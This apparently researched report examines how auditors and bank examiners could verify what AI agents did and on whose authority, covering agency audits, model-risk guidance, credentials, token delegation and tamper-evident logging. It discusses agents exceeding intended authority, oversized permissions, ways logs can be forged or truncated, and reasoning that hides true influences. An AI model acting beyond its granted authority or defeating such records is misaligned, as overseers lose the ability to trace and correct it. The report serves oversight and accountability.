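GAO first attempted a set of audit questions for AI in June 2021, when it published an accountability framework. GAO later summarized the framework as having four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each principle has key practices, with questions and procedures for auditors and other outside assessors.

Auditors' governance questions would include who is responsible for the claims agent and what authority managers have delegated for running it. Under data, auditors would ask where the claim files and training data came from and whether anyone had tested their quality. Under performance, they would ask about the agent's accuracy and the procedures for human supervision. Under monitoring, they would ask how much the agent's results could change before someone had to step in.

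These are sensible questions, and the Yellow Book lets auditors use standards and defined business practices as criteria. But the framework does not bind agencies, so an agency can reply that it never agreed to follow it. The framework also predates today's AI agents. Its questions about data and accuracy suit a model that scores cases, such as one that predicts fraud. For an agent that can open files, change records and send letters, auditors would also need to ask what permissions it has and which of its actions a person approved.

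### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Auditors usually begin by asking for a list of the agency's AI systems, and several agencies could not supply a reliable one. GAO (2026) counted 126 active AI uses in the IRS's inventory as of June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS kept 65 of the 126 out of public reporting because they were sensitive or exempt as research. GAO found that even the internal list was incomplete, and that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools.

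The most detailed of these reports is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the Agriculture Department's inspector general. The department's 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department relied entirely on the people running each system to report it once a year.

The inspectors then chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for documents showing how the department had classified them. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the required reviews. Officials also said they had not updated or written any policies to cover AI. This result does not show that any of the eight uses were unsafe. Because the inspectors did not pick the eight at random, it also does not show how many of the other 74 lacked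 a review.

The security figures are more striking because they cover the whole inventory. Department rules require a senior official to formally authorize an IT system and accept its risk before it goes into operation. Of the 82 AI uses, 73 had no such authorization, and two of the remaining nine lacked required documents. If one of those 73 systems caused harm, an auditor would have no signed authorization showing who had accepted the risk of running it.

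These findings are also relevant to the proposal by Rudolf Rojas, of the same department, to rely on risk management and monitoring instead of a human in the loop. The inspectors finished their fieldwork in March 2026, and the department agreed to all four of their recommendations. It promised a department-wide regulation on impact assessments by the end of September and, by the end of December, a process for assessing new AI before it joins the network.

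Inspectors general elsewhere reported similar gaps. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on high-impact models at the IRS, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has not assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

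The Veterans Affairs inspector general issued a preliminary warning about generative AI in health care before finishing its review. It found that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. Without a system for tracking errors, auditors cannot tell whether a lack of reported harm means the tools are safe. A later report concluded that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper safeguards, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has announced its own audit, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

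These reports mostly cover inventories, policies and approvals. None appears to describe auditors checking an AI agent's autonomous decisions against the case files. The example of the 12,000 claims therefore describes what the standards would call for, not something federal auditors have publicly done.

Agencies are also slow to act on what auditors tell them. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. GAO reports that by July 2025, three of those agencies had carried out four of the recommendations.

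### When agencies refuse: the DOGE audit

GAO's audit of DOGE concerned access to computer systems by people, not AI agents, but GAO wanted to know much the same things an auditor would ask about an agent: which systems it could open, what it could do inside them and whether it followed the security rules.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four of the six agencies acknowledged giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, which handled matters such as contracts, grants, personnel and finances. GAO could not determine the level of access, so it could not tell, for example, whether someone could only read a payroll file or also change it.

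Bracken describes what each agency gave GAO. The Education Department confirmed that two of the six people on its DOGE team had access to its systems, but did not say whether they had administrator privileges or could delete or change website content. The SEC showed that two DOGE representatives had taken its privacy and security training, but did not say whether they needed more training to use its contract system. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave the most detail, confirming various levels of access to eight systems. It also complained that GAO's requests were an undue burden and showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the executive branch manages its personnel.

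These three agencies justified their gaps by citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that neither reason reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits. When asked whether its team had followed the security rules, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued through its general counsel that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. That objection looks weak, because federal law also lets the Comptroller General evaluate agency programs without a request from Congress. Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not answer the requests.

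GAO has limited means of forcing an agency to cooperate. The Comptroller General can sue for records, but in the best-known attempt, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002. In 2026, GAO could still follow the Yellow Book's advice to limit its conclusions and disclose the gaps when evidence is seriously incomplete. It therefore reported that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their data. GAO did not find that DOGE had misused the systems, but because evidence was missing, the lack of such a finding does not show that DOGE used them properly.

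GAO learned more where it could examine the records. At the Treasury Department, it established that the DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems between January 20 and April 11, 2025, and it also found the unencrypted message. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service had not carried out any of GAO's six recommendations by September 2026.

At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO checked the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins between April 16 and July 25, 2025. The logs it checked are good evidence about those accounts in that period, but they began too late to settle an earlier allegation. On April 14, a board employee had told Congress that DOGE team members arrived in March and unlawfully entered the board's case management systems. The board's inspector general was still investigating that allegation.

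## How do bank examiners check delegated authority, and do their rules reach AI agents?

Agencies could withhold records about DOGE with little consequence because GAO has few ways to make them answer. Bank examiners have much more power over the banks they supervise, and long experience of checking who approved a loan and whether that person had the authority. But in April 2026 the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their main guidance on computer models. A rule in force since November makes it harder for examiners at two of those agencies to insist on better records.

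### The power to examine

Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code directs the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, to appoint examiners for national banks. The examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. Software cannot take an oath, so examiners who wanted to know why an AI agent made a loan would have to question the people who set it up.

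Under section 1820(d), every federally insured bank must have a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy. The OCC examines national banks, the Federal Reserve examines the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines the other state-chartered banks it insures. State regulators also examine the banks they charter.

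Many banks will buy AI agents from vendors. Section 1867(c) lets the agencies examine a service that another company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. If a software company ran a lending agent for a bank, examiners could ask the company for its records of that work.

The agencies' power is less certain if the software company rents its language model from an AI developer. The developer may have no contract with the bank and may not know that its model is approving loans. The statute covers services a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", which gives the agencies a reasonable argument for examining the developer's part. The developer could reply that it supplies a general product, not a banking service.

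### What examiners do

Before an examination, examiners send the bank a request list. For business lending, it typically includes the lending policy, a list of loans showing who approved each one, the officers' limits, the loan committee's minutes and the latest reports from the bank's own loan reviewers and auditors. The examiners use the loan list to choose a sample, usually concentrating on large, new or troubled loans. Then they read the files and interview the officers.

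Before leaving, the examiners discuss their findings with management, and the agency later sends a report to the board. More serious findings can become "matters requiring attention", which the bank has to correct. Examiners check at later visits whether the bank has corrected them.

These reports are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what examiners found. Most of the public evidence about how examiners treat AI therefore comes from official statements and journalists' unnamed sources.

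### Two loans and a $500,000 limit

A loan officer can approve loans up to a written limit that management sets under the board's lending policy. Larger loans go to a more senior officer or a committee. Most policies count loans to related borrowers together toward the limit, because businesses with the same owner often fail together.

Suppose an officer with a $500,000 limit lends $300,000 to a bakery and, two weeks later, another $300,000 to a catering company with the same owner. Each loan is within the limit, but under the bank's policy they count together as $600,000, so the second one needed the committee's approval.

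The loan list alone would not reveal this, because it shows two ordinary loans to two businesses. If the bank had 2,000 business loans and the examiners picked 60 at random, they would have about a 6 percent chance of drawing at least one of the two and less than a 0.1 percent chance of drawing both. An examiner who drew one would therefore usually not have the other, and would need a reason to look for it.

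The examiner should find that reason in the bakery's file, which would normally contain the owner's personal guarantee and a financial statement listing the owner's other businesses. The examiner could then search the loan list for the catering company, pull the second file and compare the total with the officer's limit. The committee's minutes would show that it had never approved the second loan.

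The officer's approval memo would help explain what went wrong. If the memo for the catering company mentions the bakery loan, the officer knew about the connection and either misread the policy or ignored it. If the memo lists no related loans, the examiner would ask the officer why. An officer who made an honest mistake might need training, but one who split a loan to avoid the committee could be fired.

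### The same loans, approved by an AI agent

Now suppose the bank replaces the officer with an AI agent that reads applications and approves loans of up to $500,000 by itself. The examiners make the same requests:

| Document | With the loan officer | With the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lending policy | Sets the rule on related borrowers | Still there, but may cover only officers |
| Letter giving the limit | Names the officer, the amount and the date | May not exist; a software setting may show only the current limit |
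| Credit files | Show that the businesses have the same owner | Show the same |
| Approval memo | Gives the officer's analysis and signature | May be AI-written text with nobody's signature |
| Committee minutes | Contain no approval for the second loan | Contain no approval either |
| Training and personnel file | Shows what the officer learned about the policy | Does not exist; test results may partly replace it |
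| Notes of an interview with the decision-maker | Record whether the officer knew of the connection | Do not exist; the people who set up the agent can describe only its design |

The examiner could still prove that the bank had lent $600,000 to related borrowers without the committee's approval. The examiner would find it harder to establish who had given the agent its authority, what the limit was on the day of the loan, and why the agent had missed that the borrowers were related. Government auditors would have the same difficulty finding the cause of an AI agent's mistake.

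A bank could close some of these gaps with little effort. A senior officer could sign and date a document that states the agent's limit and whether related loans count toward it, and names the person responsible. The bank could also keep a record of every later change to that document and to the agent's settings.

If the agent has extracted the owners' names from every application, the examiner can have the bank search all 2,000 loans for shared owners instead of relying on a sample. But somebody should check those names against the original files, because if the agent recorded an owner's name wrongly when it approved a loan, the search would miss that loan.

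### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, the main federal guidance on banks' use of computer models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Under the guidance, banks were expected to know which models they had, test them and have independent experts challenge them. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House science office that the guidance called for "clear roles and responsibilities" and was still an effective foundation as banks adopted AI. However, the group wanted the agencies to clarify it.

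On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but says that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

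The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on models and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

Under the new boundary, SR 26-2 could cover one part of a lending system and exclude others. Suppose a statistical model estimates the chance that the bakery will default. An AI agent reads that estimate and the tax returns and approves the loan, and a simple rule in the bank's software blocks any loan above $500,000. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model but excludes the agent that makes the decision. It also excludes the rule that limits the agent, because the guidance does not count simple rule-based software as a model.

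Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion soon afterward in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. In the meantime, she expects banks' other risk-management practices to support the adoption of AI agents. One of those practices is vendor oversight, but the agencies are also rewriting the guidance on it, and Bowman called the current version vague.

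A bank could choose to apply much of SR 26-2 to its agents anyway. The guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, taking extra care when using it for a new purpose, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. These steps would all make sense for a lending agent.

However, these methods mainly test whether a model is accurate, not whether anyone has exceeded their authority. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened. If the bakery and the catering company repaid their loans, both approvals would count as successes, even though the second broke the bank's policy. The bank would need a separate test, such as giving the agent applications from businesses with the same owner and counting how often it sends them to the committee.

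### What examiners have been asking

Examiners kept asking about AI agents after the guidance excluded them. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Daily Record, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in riskier areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One of them said AI came up in every examination.

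Several of the questions were about delegated authority. Examiners asked whether an AI system could go beyond what the bank meant it to do or see, whether the bank could shut it down with a "kill switch", and who had the authority to intervene. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards and how the bank would stop using a vendor after a security breach. The sources said the agencies were gathering information, not telling banks what to do.

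By October, regulators' questions to banks had become more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed AI, and whether they relied on AI agents for cyber defense.

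State regulators have published more detail. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so many banks will probably face these questions whether or not the federal agencies write their own.

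### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Such a request invites comments and does not bind anyone. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

Bank regulators have asked about AI before. The FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued jointly with other agencies in 2021, asked for views on governance and controls, and whether banks needed the rules clarified. The technology has changed enough since then to justify asking again, but a request for comments is only the first step toward guidance.

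Officials have meanwhile kept encouraging banks to use AI. At a May roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal financial regulators, Comptroller Jonathan Gould repeated that the model guidance was not meant for AI agents (FSOC, 2026). That month the OCC said in its regular risk report that banks "may consider" using agents for "material financial decisions". The report also warned about validation and about AI systems whose results are hard to explain, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In July, Bowman said that supervision should not hinder banks' adoption of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*.

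Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

### A higher bar for criticizing banks

SR 26-2 is not binding, and regulators cannot criticize a bank just for not following it. But they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice." Congress did not define that phrase, so the agencies and courts have worked out its meaning over several decades.

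The OCC and FDIC changed the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" for banks on November 2, 2026. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be imprudent by generally accepted standards. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

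Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention on somewhat weaker evidence, if they could reasonably expect an imprudent practice to cause material harm under foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for a violation of banking law. For lesser weaknesses they can offer only a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or show to its board.

The two loans would probably lead to no more than an observation. The officer broke the bank's policy, but probably not the law. A national bank can generally lend up to 15 percent of its capital to one borrower without security. Even if the law treated the two businesses as one borrower, $600,000 would exceed that limit only at a bank with less than $4 million of capital, and nearly all banks have far more. Lending $100,000 beyond one officer's authority would not seriously harm most banks either.

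An AI agent could make the same mistake much more often. If it approved 500 such pairs of loans, the bank would have lent $300 million to related borrowers without the required approval. If those loans were also risky, examiners would have good grounds to issue a matter requiring attention, because the OCC (2026) and FDIC, in explaining the rule, gave poor underwriting as an example of what could be unsafe or unsound. But if examiners waited for signs of material harm, they might discover the fault only after the agent had made hundreds of loans.

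Some commenters made a similar criticism, saying that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that examiners should give material financial risks priority over concerns about process and documentation. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has since urged regulators to drop the higher bar because of the risks AI poses, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

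The new definition does not apply to individuals, who remain subject to the older, broader standard covering imprudent conduct that could cause abnormal risk or loss. The agencies had proposed to include individuals but realized that one person's misconduct would rarely cause material harm to a large bank. Under the new definition, a loan officer who failed to underwrite loans properly could escape punishment, move to a smaller bank and do it again.

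Replacing the officer with an AI agent could therefore make a small breach harder to punish. Regulators could fine a careless officer or bar them from banking, but they cannot do either to software. They would instead have to show that someone was at fault in setting up or supervising the agent, or meet the higher standard for the bank itself. Federal law covers an outside contractor, such as a vendor, only if the contractor knowingly or recklessly took part in certain kinds of misconduct.

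The agencies' worry about officers who change jobs is even more serious for software, because a vendor could sell the same faulty agent to 50 banks at once, unlike an officer, who works for one bank at a time. The harm might not be material at any one bank. Examiners could still use their power over service providers to look for a pattern of harm, but only if someone compared the results across banks.

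### How securities regulators handle trading algorithms

Securities regulators have dealt with automated decisions for longer, and some of their rules apply to the people responsible for the software. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Since 2017, it has required anyone at these firms who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a stock-trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as a securities trader. The same requirement applies to anyone who supervises that work day to day.

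A comparable rule for banks would require a qualified, named person for each lending agent, which would give examiners someone to question and, if necessary, discipline. The rule would work less well when most of the agent's behavior comes from a vendor's general-purpose model. The bank employee who wrote the agent's instructions could explain them, but not why the model misread a guarantee.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, limits what automated systems can do. A broker with direct access to a stock exchange must have automatic checks that block orders above preset credit limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must generally control those checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

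The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a large stock-trading firm. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software on its servers but missed one. When trading with the new software started on August 1, old code on that server began sending erroneous orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from its customers, and it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. In 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million after finding that it lacked adequate controls to stop such orders. The SEC did not need to decide whether the software had any intent or whether a person had approved the orders.

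A bank could use the same kind of control for the two loans. Before releasing any money, its loan system could add up all lending to the same owner and block the second loan, even if the agent had misunderstood the policy. But the system would have to identify the owner without relying on the agent, for example by checking a tax number itself. Otherwise, if the agent didn't notice that the loans had the same owner, the system wouldn't block the second one.

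Limits like these work well for controlling dollar amounts, but a bank would still need people to review the agent's judgment, such as whether a $300,000 loan to a bakery is sensible.

FINRA also addressed AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended to give them or take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, limiting what agents can do and deciding where a person should be involved. The report created no new rules, but FINRA had said in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors.

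### Do existing duties fill the gap?

Some commentators think that excluding AI agents from SR 26-2 leaves a serious gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, suited language models badly but objects that the agencies replaced it with nothing. It argues that each model had an owner and an independent validator under SR 11-7. When several agents pass work to each other, one agent's mistake can spread, and the bank may be unable to say who is responsible for the result.

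Others emphasize that banks' general duties have not changed. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks even if the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that supervisors already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely.

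Stanley and Harker are right about the examiners' legal powers. Section 481 covers all of a national bank's affairs, whether a person or software conducts them, and the June questions show examiners using these powers. Consumer law also requires a bank to give rejected applicants the specific reasons, so if an agent's letters gave false reasons, examiners could cite a violation of law without showing financial harm. Applicants whose loans an agent wrongly approves get no such letter, which makes the two loans in the example harder to challenge.

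The critics are right that the exclusion matters for records, because examiners can only demand documents that a bank has. SR 11-7 was not binding either, but it gave examiners and banks a shared list of expectations. Each bank now has to decide for itself whether to write down an AI agent's limit, name its owner or keep its old settings. If a bank decides badly, the November rule makes it difficult for examiners to correct the decision until the agent has done real damage or broken the law.

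The agencies could apply their separate safety-and-soundness guidelines to AI agents. These guidelines, which another federal statute requires, call for clear lines of authority and for loan files that support an informed lending decision. If a bank falls short, its regulator can require a plan to fix the problem. The OCC and FDIC noted that the guidelines are distinct from their new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, so they could apparently ask for such a plan without first showing that material harm was likely. A bank whose AI lending agent had no written limit and no responsible officer would have trouble showing clear lines of authority. The agencies have not publicly said that they would use the guidelines this way.

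## Can an AI agent's credentials and logs prove that it stayed within its authority?

Even if the bank with the lending agent writes down the agent's $500,000 limit and names a responsible officer, an examiner who reviews the catering company's loan needs evidence that the agent followed that document. The evidence has to show which agent approved the loan, on whose authority, within what limits, and why.

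Credentials and logs can establish who acted and for whom, if the bank sets them up properly before the agent starts work. They can also show whether the agent broke a simple limit. They are much weaker evidence of why a language model decided as it did, and experiments show that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its decision.

### Which agent acted?

The agent that ordered $300,000 of servers used a contracting officer's login, so the purchasing system would have recorded the officer's name whether the officer or the software placed the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's cybersecurity guidance, considers sharing credentials in this way a common and serious mistake. Its August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the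 identity of the person or system operating it.

Separate credentials support non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny actions that the records attribute to them. A contracting officer who shares a login with an agent can blame the agent for any order that turns out badly, and no one could disprove that from the login records. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

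Some credentials are easier to misuse than others. Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Safer credentials expire quickly and require the agent to sign each request with a secret key that it never sends. A thief who copies such a credential cannot use it without the secret key.

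An AI agent's credential identifies an account, not the software behind it. A bank could replace the language model inside its lending agent and keep the same account, so an examiner would also need a record of which model was running on the day of the loan.

### On whose authority?

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one program use another without the user's password, as when a calendar app reads someone's email. The program presents a token, a piece of data from a trusted server that sets out what the program may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined an extension, usually called RFC 8693, that can record one party acting for another. At the bank, it would work like this:

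1. The responsible loan officer signs in, and the bank's authorization server issues a token that identifies the officer.
2. The agent sends the server the officer's token along with a token of its own.
3. The server checks both tokens, and checks whether the bank allows this agent to act for this officer.
4. The server issues a new token that identifies the officer as the subject and the agent, in a field called "act", as the party acting.
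5. The agent presents the new token to the loan system, which can log both names.

RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the officer. The loan system then cannot tell the agent from the officer, so a bank's use of token exchange alone should not satisfy an examiner. If the agent hands work to a second agent, another exchange can produce a token that lists both agents, one nested inside the other. The receiving system bases its access decision on the current agent, and the earlier one is listed only for information.

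A token that names both the agent and the officer is good evidence that the bank's systems treated the agent as acting for the officer, but it does not prove that the officer had the authority to lend. The server would have issued the same token if the officer's limit had lapsed the day before and nobody had updated the server. Such a token also would not show that a federal contracting officer knew about a particular order, and the procurement regulation's definition of a signature requires that knowledge.

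### Within what limits?

Tokens usually express permissions as broad labels, such as "approve loans". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detail, such as a maximum amount. NIST also points to work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry such details along a chain of agents so that permissions shrink at each step. If the lending agent asks a second agent to fetch the catering company's tax return, the second agent should be allowed to read only that return, for a few minutes, and not to approve anything. Token exchange lets a program ask for narrower permissions, but the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower.

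Limiting what each agent can lend does not limit what they can lend together. An agent with a $500,000 limit could give two helper agents permission to lend $500,000 each. Each helper's token would be within the limit, but together the helpers could lend $1 million. The bank would also have to check the total, as it would for the bakery and catering loans.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, report that agents they deployed at a financial company had far broader permissions than any task needed. The agents checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no process for fitting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents used general-purpose accounts. Access reviews then found permissions that no job role justified, because the reviews assumed that every account belonged to an employee with defined duties.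 Auditors could treat that as a control failure even if nobody had misused the accounts. The paper covers only the writers' own deployment, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how common it is.

An organization could start an agent with very few permissions and have a person approve each additional one. NIST warns that people who receive too many of these requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. The log would then contain a human approval for each added permission, but the approvals would prove little more than that someone had clicked "allow."

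### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard for identifying and authorizing agents. On February 5, 2026, its cybersecurity center published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments until April 2. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

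The August post drew on those comments, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. By mid-November, NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential" and invited comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses where the concept paper had "AI".

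In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines should help prevent theft of an agent's token, but they don't settle how to record authority when one agent starts a second and the second calls a third. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that NIST treats such chains as an unsolved problem.

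### What a log entry has to hold

The agents that Guda and colleagues deployed logged their tool use, but internal auditors could not match the entries to individual customers' cases. The auditors and staff also found an outdated policy still in the agents' reference files, which made the agents require extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Both problems would be hard to trace in a log without a case number and a policy version. Guda and colleagues concluded that the most important place to record evidence was wherever one agent passed its work to another.

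A useful record of the catering company's loan might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Catering company's application, March 14, 10:32 a.m. |
| Agent | Lending agent 3, with the exact model version and instructions |
| Authority | Acting for the named loan officer, under a token issued at 10:30 |
| Limit | $500,000, including related borrowers, under the January policy |
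| Documents read | Application, tax return and owner's guarantee, with the version of each |
| Searches and results | Search for other loans to the same owner; none found |
| Action | Approved $300,000; the loan system accepted it |

The entry on searches would help the examiner most. If it were missing, the examiner could infer that the agent probably never looked for related loans. The entry shows a search that found nothing, even though the bakery's loan was already on the books, so the fault probably lies in the search or the bank's data. A skipped search and a search that missed the loan need different repairs, and the examiner can tell which happened without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

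Federal guidance on agents that exceed their instructions also emphasizes records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to organizations that use them.

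### Detecting changes to the log

Hash-chaining makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes the limit in entry 40 from $500,000 to $750,000, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Updating that copy changes entry 41's own fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

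Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, or delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the bank can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organization. A forger would then have to alter that organization's copy as well. Large systems often arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 fingerprints.

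Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an agent's records by whose tampering an auditor could detect:

| Grade and type of record | Agent alters it | Operator alters it later | Vendor alters it later | Vendor fabricates it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: The agent's own account | No | No | No | No |
| 1: Ordinary log held by the operator or vendor | Yes | No | No | No |
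| 2: Signed, chained log with outside witnesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3: The same, from hardware that certifies which code ran | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a grade 3 record would fail if an attacker had compromised the certifying hardware. Most banks and agencies could reach grade 2 with established methods, similar to those behind the public logs that help web browsers detect fraudulent security certificates.

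An intact log can also be misleading. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements from a company that recorded fingerprints of content at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. At 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part it had read. Likewise, if a lending agent stopped reading a loan file before the last page, which contained the owner's guarantee, a tamper-proof log would preserve the record of an incomplete reading. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that every important record state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

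### Running the decision again

An examiner with a complete log might give the agent the same file again to see whether it makes the same decision. Han (2026) tested how well this works in four experiments, published in August in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*.

The first used 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Han ran each case three times on each of four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The second version's most common decision matched the first's in all 32 cases, but agreement then fell to 29. Every changed decision was more cautious. The cases that changed in the third version were not the same as those that changed in the fourth, so an auditor could not have identified the affected decisions from the overall agreement rate.

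Replay was much more reliable when the model stayed the same. A small model on Han's computer, with its randomness setting at zero, gave its usual answer in all 320 runs. A version of Claude Haiku on Anthropic's servers, also set to zero, gave a different answer once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, which does not accept that setting, gave a different answer once in 960 runs, when it referred a clear loan approval for further review. One different answer is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that fixing the model version does not guarantee an identical result.

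Another experiment kept the model the same and changed how many agents handled a case. A single agent and a chain of ten each gave consistent answers, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. An examiner who wanted to repeat a decision would therefore need to know how the bank had arranged its agents as well as which model it used. When Han allowed some randomness, the ten-agent chain's written record differed between runs in every case, and its final decision differed in 25. In the other seven, the decision stayed the same although the records differed, so matching decisions did not show that the process had been the same.

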